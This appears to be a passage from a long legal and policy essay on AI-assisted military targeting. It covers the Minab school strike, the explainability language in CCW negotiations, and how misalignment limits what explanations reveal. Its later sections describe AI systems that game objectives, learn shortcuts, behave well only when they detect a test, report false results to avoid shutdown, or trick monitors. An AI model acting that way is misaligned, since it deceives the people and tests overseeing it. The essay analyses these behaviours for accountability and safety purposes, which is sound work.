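On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths. Iranian state media counted 182, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

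The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two US officials who said that a military inquiry had preliminarily found that the United States carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) observed that no other country in the war uses Tomahawk missiles. According to Just Security, the inquiry traced the error to old data. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target when the site was part of an adjacent Iranian naval base. Satellite images later showed that between 2013 and 2016 the school had been fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds.

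A July 2026 letter from a group of U.S. senators summarises press reports about findings that the Pentagon had not released. According to these reports, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without correcting the database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored these alerts for "expediency".

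No published official finding establishes what part AI played in the Iran school strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Maven Smart System helped identify priority targets and choose weapons for the campaign, but this doesn't show that Maven proposed the school as a target. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had done so, but EconoTimes still described AI's role as unresolved in late October. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* had quoted sources who emphasized the role of humans rather than AI.

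Claims about the role of language models also conflict. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up target lists. Amnesty International USA quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "a human made that final call, not Claude". The retired general David Petraeus has said he believes this too. Even if a person did make the final decision, that doesn't establish what they had read or how long they had to read it.

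*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) argues that whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow a question, and that AI carried faulty intelligence into operations at unprecedented speed, leaving people fewer chances to notice it. This is plausible for a campaign that struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). It is less certain for this school, because the error had reportedly survived several reviews over the years before the war, and a slower campaign might have repeated it.

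If Maven did recommend the school, a faithful explanation might have read: "Listed as a naval facility in the intelligence database." That would have been true, but it would have made the strike look justified. The date of the last review would have been more useful, since the reported alerts warned of outdated information. Investigators therefore need to know who saw the alerts, who decided to bypass them, and what that person thought would happen. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Kaine (2026) asked seven questions about the strike. They concern procedures, the target list or the release of the report, and none requires explaining how an AI model works.

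The evidence for the state's responsibility is already fairly strong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and comparing the database with recent satellite images was surely feasible during weeks of planning. The United States could hardly excuse itself by arguing that the analyst's note was in the wrong tool, because both the analyst and the tool belonged to its armed forces.

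A war crime is harder to prove. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was one, but criminal courts require more proof than fact-finding missions do. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst who alleged in a documentary that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about records that had gone unreviewed for years. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that relying on data known to be outdated is reckless disregard for civilians. If the allegations about the alerts are also true, whoever bypassed the alerts may have known that some targets were probably wrong without knowing that this one was a school. That could amount to recklessness, but the ICC required more in Katanga's case.

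### Secrecy

Like Lewis, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes opaque software inside secret institutions as a "double black box", which is also the title of her 2025 book. Even the officials who use the software may not understand how it reaches its results, and secrecy prevents legislators, courts and the public from finding out what those officials know. Explaining the software helps with the first problem, but not with the second if the institution keeps the explanation secret.

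In the Minab case, secrecy has so far been the greater obstacle. Three sources told CNN that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had "locked down" the interviews with service members so that only a handful of officers could read them. By early July the Pentagon had not asked the DIA for the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace this review, since agencies involved in the strike should not examine it. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why Central Command had held the investigator's findings since April. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest.

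Secrecy also affects strikes that nobody investigates, and logs and explanations are of little use if nobody reads them. In May, the head of Central Command told senators that there was one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions (The Intercept, 2026). An official told The Intercept that the command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one.

Armed forces can legitimately keep secret how a targeting system works, because an enemy could exploit its weaknesses. In their letter, the senators asked for the complete report for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. A court could similarly let judges and lawyers with security clearance examine a classifier in private. The accused may need this access as much as the prosecution does. If a classified engineering report is the only proof that the fault with netting was hidden, a court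 that never sees the report could convict an officer it would otherwise have cleared.

### Compensation without fault

Crootof argues that victims should receive compensation even when nobody has committed a crime and the state has broken no rule. She has developed this idea since 2016 under the name "war torts", by analogy with the civil law of accidents. Current law offers no remedy for accidental harm to civilians. She points out that individual victims may receive nothing even when a court convicts someone or holds a state responsible.

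Under such a scheme, the farmer's family would have to show that the strike killed him and that he was a civilian. They would not need a heatmap, the officer's training record or proof of anyone's intent. The army could pay them without revealing how the classifier works, although it might still have to admit that it carried out the strike. States may resist even that admission, and critics could object that payment lets armies treat civilian deaths as a routine expense. Compensation should therefore supplement prosecutions, since a commander who knowingly attacks civilians should not be able to avoid trial by paying.

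Requiring an army to pay even when it is not at fault would also give it a financial reason to understand its own weapons. When liability depends on knowledge, an army that never investigates the problem with netting may escape blame for the lorries it destroys. If it had to pay for each lorry regardless of what it knew, it would save money by finding and correcting the problem.

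## What states and armed forces have agreed to require

Making armies pay for every mistaken strike would give them a reason to understand their weapons. Governments could also agree to require that military AI be explainable. Additional Protocol I contains no such rule. American and NATO policies do use the word "explainable", and in 2026 governments argued over whether a UN text on autonomous weapons should use it too.

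States argued in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group works by consensus, so a single state can keep a word out of its texts.

### The December 2025 draft

From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text" that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, recommends that states ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". The two ways it names to achieve this are testing, including realistic simulations, and guidance and training for operators and the chain of command. A separate clause recommends "understandable human-machine interfaces". The text does not contain the words "explainable", "predictable" or "traceable".

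All of this concerns what a weapon does rather than why. If engineers found that the armed aircraft attacks lorries in snow, and trained its commanders not to launch it in snow, they would have followed the recommendation without examining the network's inner workings. The draft is therefore closer to Wood's view, that commanders only need to predict a weapon's effects, than to Kwik and Van Engers's.

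The draft also addresses predictability in substance, and in stronger terms. One clause prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Another recommends that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time.

The clause on understanding uses "should" and appears in a list of steps that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". That heading is poor evidence that the law doesn't require understanding, because the same list includes legal reviews of new weapons, which Article 36 already makes compulsory for most states.

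### The debate on paragraph 40(c)

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text from June 2026 and a draft final report from 7 July. By the time delegates debated the draft on 2 September, paragraph 40(c) referred to predictability, explainability and traceability. The United Nations (2026) produced the transcript of that debate by automatic speech recognition and does not treat it as official. It has "laws" for LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) and is missing some paragraph letters, so individual words may be wrong, but the delegates' positions are clear enough.

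Mexico welcomed the three terms as a foundation for human control and accountability. Spain called them cornerstones of IHL compliance, and Panama wanted the paragraph left as it was. Peru asked to keep the predictability and reliability requirements and to mention the traceability and explainability of a system's effects. Ukraine defended predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user of a weapon wants both.

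Other governments accepted the terms but wanted to limit them. France had proposed adding "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this. Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard the paragraph set. Australia answered that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgment that IHL requires.

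Qualifying the requirement with "adequately" is a good choice, because nobody can fully explain a large neural network, and an unqualified requirement would either ban such networks or be meaningless. The word leaves each army to judge its own weapons, but Article 57 already relies on "feasible" and Article 51 on "excessive", and lawyers have been able to argue about particular attacks under both.

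Britain also wanted "sufficiently" and objected to "traceable". Its delegate said the term generally refers to reconstructing a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. Because that meaning is close to explainability, she suggested using "explainability" alone.

She was right about the usual meaning, but merging the two terms would lose a distinction. Engineers may be able to explain in general how a classifier works but, without records, be unable to find out what it did on a particular morning. A text that mentions only explainability doesn't require the army to keep those records.

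Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security made the most useful proposal. In a joint statement, they accepted that the meaning of the terms was uncertain and suggested writing the substance into the paragraphs where it mattered, in place of a list of labels. They thought the draft already did most of this:

| Term | Where they found its substance in the draft |
|---|---|
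| Predictability | The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate |
| Reliability | The clauses on stable performance, testing and bias in data |
| Explainability | The clauses on understanding a weapon's expected use, effects, capabilities and limitations |
| Traceability | Hardly anywhere |

To fill the last gap, they proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, under which states should keep operational logs and similar records so that they could later reconstruct what an autonomous weapon had done. The substance of paragraph 40(c) would then remain elsewhere in the text even if the group failed to agree on that paragraph.

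### Which words survived

The chair circulated a revised draft the next morning, in which paragraph 40 became paragraph 39 because he had deleted an earlier one. He kept the contested terms, which he said were important to many delegations, and added an explanation of what they required in this context. According to a transcript of that session (United Nations, 2026), he also changed "understood" to "can be understood" because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure.

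This small change weakens the clause considerably. Suppose an engineer writes a report on the classifier's problem with netting and nobody forwards it. The report makes it possible to understand the weapon's effects, which is enough under the revised wording. The army would have fallen short of the December wording, because the commander who launches the aircraft does not understand those effects.

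The revision also shortened the paragraph on investigations to what the chair called its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The shortened version probably leaves out the sentence on logs that the two institutes had wanted to add.

The American delegate welcomed the new draft. He described the remaining work as technical, saying that the text had to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark whatever was not a legal principle. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, relays the Washington Post's account of the last day. American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text in a closed meeting, after civil society observers had left and the UN had switched off its cameras. Each country had brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The deletions included the requirements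 that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike.

The group adopted its report by consensus. The report is officially dated 4 September, but the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The chair had announced on the afternoon of the 4th that he would "stop the clock".

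The report still includes a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of autonomous weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". In den Bosch said the measures for reducing risk rest on this requirement when he presented the report to a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations transcript. The Post reported that "predictable" and "reliable" were deleted. In den Bosch's summary doesn't mention "explainable" or "traceable", and the Post's list of deletions, as Xinhua relayed it, doesn't include them. They were most likely deleted too, because they had been in the same subparagraph as "predictable".

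In den Bosch called the agreed elements "a monumental result", while Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Austria told the preparatory meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations. It said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, but it still considered the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat".

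Even the remaining wording may not bind any state. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the adoption, Türkiye stated its view that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. It also denied that the text obliges anyone to share source code or training data, which an outside expert might need to examine a weapon.

### The mandate until 2028

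The GGE had recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide how the group should continue. The conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank.

Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline. By the last night, the wording had changed from a "protocol" to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both wordings, and both had been removed by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

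According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The mandate therefore leaves both the content and the legal force of the instrument undecided. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide how people control these weapons. If Russia keeps that position, it can block a binding text in 2028, as it did in 2026.

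States could restore "explainable" during the drafting, but the governments that disliked the words around it will still be taking part. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must pursue them outside the CCW. A separate treaty could include any word its supporters liked, but it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia probably would not join.

### What the Pentagon requires of itself

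American policy contains much of what American diplomats reportedly removed in Geneva. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under its broad definition of "traceable", relevant personnel must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and the department must use auditable methods and data sources. This covers part of what other governments call explainability, which gives some support to the British view that traceability and explainability overlap.

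The principles apply to all of the department's AI. For weapons, the main document is DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the directive incorporates the text of the principles. It also goes further than the principles by using the disputed word "explainable". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive as calling for sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and 'explainable' by relevant personnel".

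The American directive calls for systems to be explainable *by* relevant personnel, which means somebody in the department can explain them, and that person may be an engineer. The British delegate in Geneva wanted outputs to be explainable *to* the people who make decisions about developing and using the weapon. An army could meet the American wording if one laboratory understood the system and the commanders did not, although the directive's other provisions on training would count against that.

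The directive also does not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities or to systems that the department does not consider weapon systems. It covers the armed aircraft with the launcher classifier, but probably not the same classifier on an officer's screen. The GGE text likewise covers only systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. The requirements written for weapons therefore do not cover tools such as Maven, which suggest targets and leave the attack to people. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

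The directive also binds only the department, which can relax it. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary may waive the special reviews of autonomous weapons "in cases of urgent military need". A foreign victim cannot rely on the directive, and the United States can rewrite it without any other government's agreement.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, so the new version was due on 3 September, the day before the GGE's last session. 谭 reports that the government had not published one by late September. The 2023 text applies until a replacement takes effect. The new version could keep the word "explainable", but recent policy suggests fewer restraints. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes an earlier order requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their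 models, and interprets it as a sign that the Pentagon would reassess its previous limits.

A government can reasonably follow a standard that it refuses to let others impose on it, because it can waive its own rule in an emergency and doesn't have to defend its reading of the rule to an adversary. This would explain the American position in Geneva even if the Pentagon doesn't want unpredictable weapons. It also means that the American commitment lasts only as long as the current policy does.

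### NATO, Britain and the ICRC

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use, one of which is "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, and the allies are to achieve this partly through review and validation at NATO or national level. The alliance kept the principles when it revised the strategy in 2024. They are political commitments, and as a NATO member, the United States has accepted "explainability" internationally at least once.

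The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI uses the word "understanding" instead. It requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. This is a stronger requirement than the GGE's "can be understood", because people must actually understand the system, and it covers outputs as well as effects. JSP 936, a ministry directive of November 2024, turns the policy's principles into instructions for defence staff.

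The ICRC asks for the most, because its proposed treaty ban would require understanding how a weapon functions as well as its effects. A test record can show that the armed aircraft attacks lorries in snow, but understanding how it functions would mean knowing something about what the network responds to.

| Text | What it calls for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal, 2026 | A ban on weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain | None unless states adopt it |
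| GGE on LAWS draft, December 2025 | Capabilities, limitations and effects that "are understood" | None |
| GGE report, September 2026 | Use and effects that "can be understood" | None of its own |
| DoD directive, 2023 | Sources "explainable" by relevant personnel | Binds the department, which is rewriting it |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Appropriately understandable and transparent AI | Political commitment |
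| British policy, 2022 | Systems and outputs that relevant individuals appropriately understand | Binds the ministry |

Nearly all of these texts contain a qualifier such as "appropriately" or "sufficiently", or do not specify how much understanding is enough. None gives a test that a reviewer could apply to the launcher classifier.

### Do the words add to the law?

Two opposing camps in Geneva argued that IHL already covers the matter. Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute did so to keep the substance of the terms. They said predictability is an implicit requirement of the law, because the rules on proportionality and precautions presume that an attacker can foresee an attack's effects. Russia argued that IHL applies fully to these weapons, so states need no further restrictions. Britain took a position between them, saying that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning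 but all are in wide technical use.

The institutes are right about predictability, and the word adds little to Articles 51 and 57. A reliability requirement follows in part from those articles, because a weapon's error rate affects how much harm its user should expect.

IHL, by contrast, requires explainability only where people need an explanation to foresee a weapon's effects, verify a target or check that evidence is independent. A requirement that every autonomous weapon be explainable would therefore add to the law. Australia's version, under which a weapon would need to be explainable enough to inform the human judgment that IHL requires, would mostly restate the law.

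There is also little evidence of a customary rule. The American, NATO and British texts are policies that their makers can change, so they hardly show that these states feel legally bound. Spain and Mexico linked explainability to legal compliance, but Türkiye expressly said that even the "must" clauses do not reflect settled custom. Deleting the words from the report doesn't abolish any duty either, since the report doesn't create legal obligations.

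Two governments sent some twenty lawyers and worked into the night to change the text, which would be odd if the terms only restated the law. They probably did so because even a non-binding text can affect how people apply vague rules. Article 57 requires "feasible" precautions, and an investigator could cite a consensus document that recommends explainable systems as evidence of what armies consider feasible. An army that had never checked what its classifier responded to would then find it harder to defend its conduct. This gives states that expect to be bombed a reason to want such a document and states that expect to be accused a reason to avoid it.

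The proposal on logs would have added most clearly to existing duties. States must already investigate suspected war crimes, but Additional Protocol I does not specify which records to keep, so an army can order an honest inquiry into a strike and find that the software has overwritten everything. The proposed sentence used "should", which would have made it a recommendation. It would have been easier to follow than the demands for explainability, because engineers already know how to store a frame, a score and a version number. Any government can order its forces to keep these records without waiting for 2028.

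## How misalignment changes what an explanation must show

Logs and heatmaps can help people find out how a system made a mistake. But a system can also cause harm by doing what it learned to do. A system is misaligned if it pursues goals or follows rules of behaviour that its makers and users did not intend. An explanation that satisfies an officer or a court may not reveal the misalignment.

### Misalignment, malfunction and misuse

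The launcher classifier can mark a farm lorry as a launcher for different reasons. If ice on the lens blurred the picture, the system malfunctioned. If an officer lowered the threshold to 0.3 to produce more targets, a person misused a working system. If the network marked the lorry because it had learned to look for netting, it is misaligned. Every part works, but the network consistently applies a rule the army never wanted.

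An enemy can also fool a system by exploiting the rule its makers intended it to follow. The Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) describes a hypothetical convoy that transmits humanitarian codes, so that software classifies it as medical and recommends holding fire. Minutes later, the convoy launches loitering munitions at the defenders.

Malfunction and misalignment are harder to separate when conditions change. If snow makes the classifier's scores erratic, the network has malfunctioned and can no longer do the task. But a network that reliably gives netting high scores is misaligned. It detects the wrong thing well, and cleaning the lens won't correct that. An article in HSToday argues for separating crashes from the actions of misaligned systems because they need different remedies.

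### Three forms of misalignment

Engineers may give a system a badly specified objective. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine a weapon that is meant to reduce enemy presence and measures that presence by the sound of gunfire. The weapon attacks construction sites and fireworks because silencing them also lowers its measure of enemy presence. Legal rules are especially hard to turn into measures. Kwik (2026) warns in *Risks to IHL Compliance* that developers who struggle to translate abstract norms into specifications may build in features that break the law.

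*Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, Lieber Institute, 2025) gives a more detailed example. An AI agent learns by trial and error to defend a military network, with the goal of minimising successful cyberattacks. The agent can set up decoys, and its data show that attackers hit ICRC systems less often, so it disguises the military network as the ICRC's. Nobody told it to do this or that some disguises are illegal.

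A system can also learn a shortcut that works only in training conditions. The objective may be correct, but more than one rule satisfies it, as with the classifier that looks for netting. Colijn and Podar give the example of a drone that should track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. Ordinary software checks are of limited use against this because they compare a program with a written specification, and a Naval Postgraduate School report notes that an AI system's specification is often only implicit.

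Misalignment is hardest to find in a system that behaves well when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines deceptive alignment as misalignment that is difficult to detect because the system at least initially appears benign. In Colijn and Podar's scenario, a surveillance system identifies enemy positions accurately in testing, but in use it reports false ones to avoid being shut down for underperformance. They don't explain how the system would come to care about being shut down, so the scenario illustrates deceptive alignment without showing that it is likely. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists a subtler hazard, in which a system does what its controllers order, but for reasons of its own. The controllers can then infer little from its obedience about what it will do when those reasons no longer apply.

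### Three classifiers with the same record

Suppose an army has three versions of the launcher classifier. On the same test range, each found 97 of 100 launchers and wrongly marked two lorries. All three display the same reason whenever they mark a vehicle, "launch tubes on a heavy lorry".

- The sound version responds to launch tubes.
- The netting version responds to netting, which hung over the launchers in the test. Its stated reason is plausible but not faithful.
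- The time-code version responds to launch tubes if the footage has the test range's time code in the corner. Without the time code, it marks almost any large lorry. Staff had labelled the range footage carefully, but in the other training images they had labelled nearly every large vehicle a launcher.

The time-code version is the most instructive because its explanations on the test range can be faithful. The tubes did produce the high scores there. A RISE heatmap of a correctly marked launcher would not highlight the time code, since hiding it leaves the score high. To detect the time code's effect, the engineers would have to make a heatmap of a lorry that the network had correctly rejected, because hiding the time code would then raise the score sharply. They would miss this effect if they only examined why the system marked its targets.

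More tests on the range would not separate the versions. Suppose the engineers start out 90% sure that they have the sound version, and give the netting version 8% and the time-code version 2%. After a test, the probability of each version is

P(version | results) = P(version) × P(results | version) ÷ (the sum of the same product for all three versions)

If all three are equally likely to produce the results, the probabilities stay at 90, 8 and 2, however many trials the engineers run. They then try something new and put ten launchers without netting on the range. The sound and time-code versions each find such a launcher 95% of the time, and the netting version 55% of the time. The classifier finds all ten:

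| Version | Probability before | Chance of finding all ten | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 60% | 97.8% |
| Netting | 8% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| Time-code | 2% | 60% | 2.2% |

The test almost rules out the netting version. It also makes the time-code version slightly more likely, because as long as the time code is visible, that version passes every test the sound version passes.

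A commander who has only the test record and the stated reasons cannot tell the versions apart before launch. During use, an officer at a screen might soon notice that the time-code version was marking nearly every lorry. The officer probably wouldn't notice a fault that appeared only once in a thousand vehicles, and with the armed aircraft nobody would be watching.

A reviewer who thought of netting could expose the netting version by testing it on lorries under netting. To expose the time-code version, the reviewer needs a test that doesn't look like a test, such as footage from ordinary patrols that people have labelled independently. Such a test is easy to arrange for a classifier. It is much harder to build for a planning assistant, because the reports and orders it reads contain far more clues that it is in an exercise, such as invented place names.

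The alternative is to look inside the system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz say that research into how neural networks function is not yet mature enough to provide evidence that all experts would accept. A reviewer who found a suspicious pattern inside the time-code version could still run another test, since that doesn't require conclusive evidence.

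Investigators have the advantage of starting with an actual failure. They could expose the netting version by erasing the netting from the stored frame, but the time-code version could mislead them. If their laboratory plays the frame through the same equipment as the test range, which adds a time code, the network will correctly reject the lorry, and they might conclude that the officer had misread the screen. The only evidence against this would be the original log, which records a score of 0.94. Even then, they would have to rule out a software update before suspecting that the network behaves differently in the laboratory.

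### Two demands on an explanation

People who want to hold someone responsible for an attack ask different things of an explanation from people who want to find misalignment:

| | Legal accountability | Finding misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually one decision, such as the strike on a lorry | A lasting tendency, including in situations nobody has tried |
| Audience | Officers, lawyers and judges | Engineers and researchers |
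| Source | May be mistaken | May be systematically misleading |
| Standard | Enough for a reasonable judgement | Enough to rule out hidden behaviour |

Legal procedures vary in how far they examine a weapon's general behaviour. A weapons review is about that behaviour, so it has the best chance of catching misalignment. A trial is the least likely to catch it, because once the court has established what the officer saw and knew, it may have no reason to ask whether the same network would attack an ambulance next month.

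An engineer might show that a group of units in a weapon's neural network becomes active only on the test range. This could be the most important fact about the weapon, but a commander without the engineer's expertise can't use it until someone translates it into an instruction such as "do not launch".

Courts use cross-examination and the threat of prosecution to deal with witnesses who lie, but these methods don't work well on an AI planning assistant. If its developers trained it on people's approval of its answers, they rewarded reasons that people liked. Its explanations may then be most reassuring where they are least accurate, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone. The same training also shapes its answers to further questions, so those answers are not an independent check on its explanations.

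The largest difference between judging a commander's decision and ruling out hidden behaviour in a system is the standard that must be met. A commander's judgement can be wrong and still lawful if it was reasonable. To rule out hidden behaviour, engineers have to show that it would not occur in any situation the system could meet, and explanations of individual decisions cannot show this, however good or numerous they are.

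Meeting the stricter standard would not satisfy the law either. A perfectly aligned system that receives a ten-year-old entry listing a site as a naval base may recommend striking the school that now stands there. Investigators would still need to know who failed to update the entry.

### How analysts of AI accidents treat explanations

Security analysts have written about these failures for years, mostly as accidents. In *AI Accidents*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Arnold and Toner (2021) divide them into three types. In a robustness failure, unusual inputs make the system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system tries to achieve something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

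Misalignment from a bad objective is a specification problem, while explanations are part of assurance. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) presents interpretability as a means to assurance, compares it to a soldier explaining his actions before a court-martial, and concludes that systems in high-stakes settings must be "interpretable by human operators".

Rudner and Toner want operators to be able to ensure that a system works as intended, which is different from making them trust it. Arnold and Toner treat excessive trust as one of the causes of accidents. In one of their fictional cases, software suddenly sends ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's strange decisions had always turned out well before. The Gradient's *Interpretability in Machine Learning* also lists trust and safety as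 separate reasons for wanting interpretability.

The CSET briefs mostly assume that the information reaching the operator is honest. They warn that it may be missing, too complex or badly displayed. Arnold and Toner mention a robot that learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it had succeeded, and they note that an AI system might learn to resist control. But their example of resistance is an autopilot designed to soften pilots' sudden movements of the controls.

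Rudner and Toner come closest to addressing the problem of shortcuts. They reproduce a heatmap in which a network identifies a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. The heatmap exposes the shortcut, but they point out that it doesn't help an observer understand what would have changed the result. The same limitation would keep a heatmap from revealing the fault in the time-code version, which is visible only in what would have happened without the time code.

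CSET's later *AI for Military Decision-Making* warns that language models can fabricate justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It recommends mainly organisational remedies. Commanders should set the time, place and context for using a system, operators should pass examinations, and units should document incidents and certify themselves regularly. These measures would help with the netting version, because an incident report from one unit could warn the others. They would be much weaker against a system that can detect a certification exercise.

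*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and makes alignment a criterion for deciding whether a military system is ready for use. It calls misaligned AI an "active liability" rather than just a neutral tool that has failed. But it proposes assessing alignment partly through structured scenario tests, which all three classifiers could pass.

### What the law requires when someone suspects misalignment

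Some rules can be violated even if the operators neither intended nor foresaw the violation. Kwik and Wiese argue that Article 38 of Additional Protocol I is one, because it prohibits misuse of the red cross emblem absolutely. The cyber-defence agent would violate it by displaying the emblem on a military network, even if the disguise fooled nobody. Perfidy under Article 37, by contrast, requires an intent to deceive. Kwik and Wiese also think the agent could lawfully pose as a civilian network if it did so purely for defence.

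The rules on attacks depend more on what people expected, so it matters whether someone suspected a problem. Suppose an engineer notices on Monday that cropping the time code out of a few images changes the classifier's scores. She doesn't yet know why, but she warns headquarters. The armed aircraft is due to fly over farmland on Tuesday.

Article 51 prohibits attacks with a means of combat whose effects "cannot be limited" as the protocol requires. Suspicion about the network doesn't prove that the aircraft is such a means. One warhead and forty minutes of fuel limit what it can destroy, whatever the network does. These physical limits are valuable because they don't depend on the suspect software, whereas a boundary that the network itself must respect offers little reassurance. Even so, a single warhead can kill a farmer, and an aircraft that attacks any large lorry isn't directed at a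 military objective. Physical limits would largely resolve the problem only if they kept the aircraft over an area without civilians.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. Lawyers commonly read "operations" more broadly than "attacks", so the duty plausibly covers the daily use of a planning assistant as well as the launch of a weapon. The word "constant" suggests that the duty continues after a weapons review approves the system. After Monday's warning, the army could crop the time code from fifty field images and compare the scores within an hour. Flying on Tuesday without this check would be very hard to defend. If no quick test existed, the army could still move the classifier back to an officer's screen until the engineers had an answer.

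The warning matters because it is specific. Every army knows that neural networks can be misaligned, and if this general knowledge made their use unlawful, no army could lawfully use one. General knowledge still has some effect, however. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in civil liability, published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions mean that a deployer ought to know such harm can occur. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the deployer. IHL is not the law of negligence, but the reasoning fits its duty to take feasible precautions. Known incidents elsewhere call for general measures, such as tests on field footage and a way to stop the system, while evidence about a particular system calls for a check before its next use.

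If the commander read the warning, launched anyway and killed a farmer, the strength of his defence would depend on which court tried him. The ICC would be unlikely to convict him, because suspecting that a classifier may be faulty falls short of knowing that it will attack civilians. The ICTY's standard includes recklessness, so the warning would be central to the case even if he had not read it, and the case would be much stronger if he had. The state could be responsible under either standard, since it failed to take a feasible precaution.

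The commander might reply that he did check, by asking for the classifier's explanation, which mentioned launch tubes. This should not help him much, because the time-code version gives the same explanation, so asking for it could not have settled the doubt. A check is reasonable only if its result would probably have been different had the suspicion been true.

### Can a narrow classifier be misaligned?

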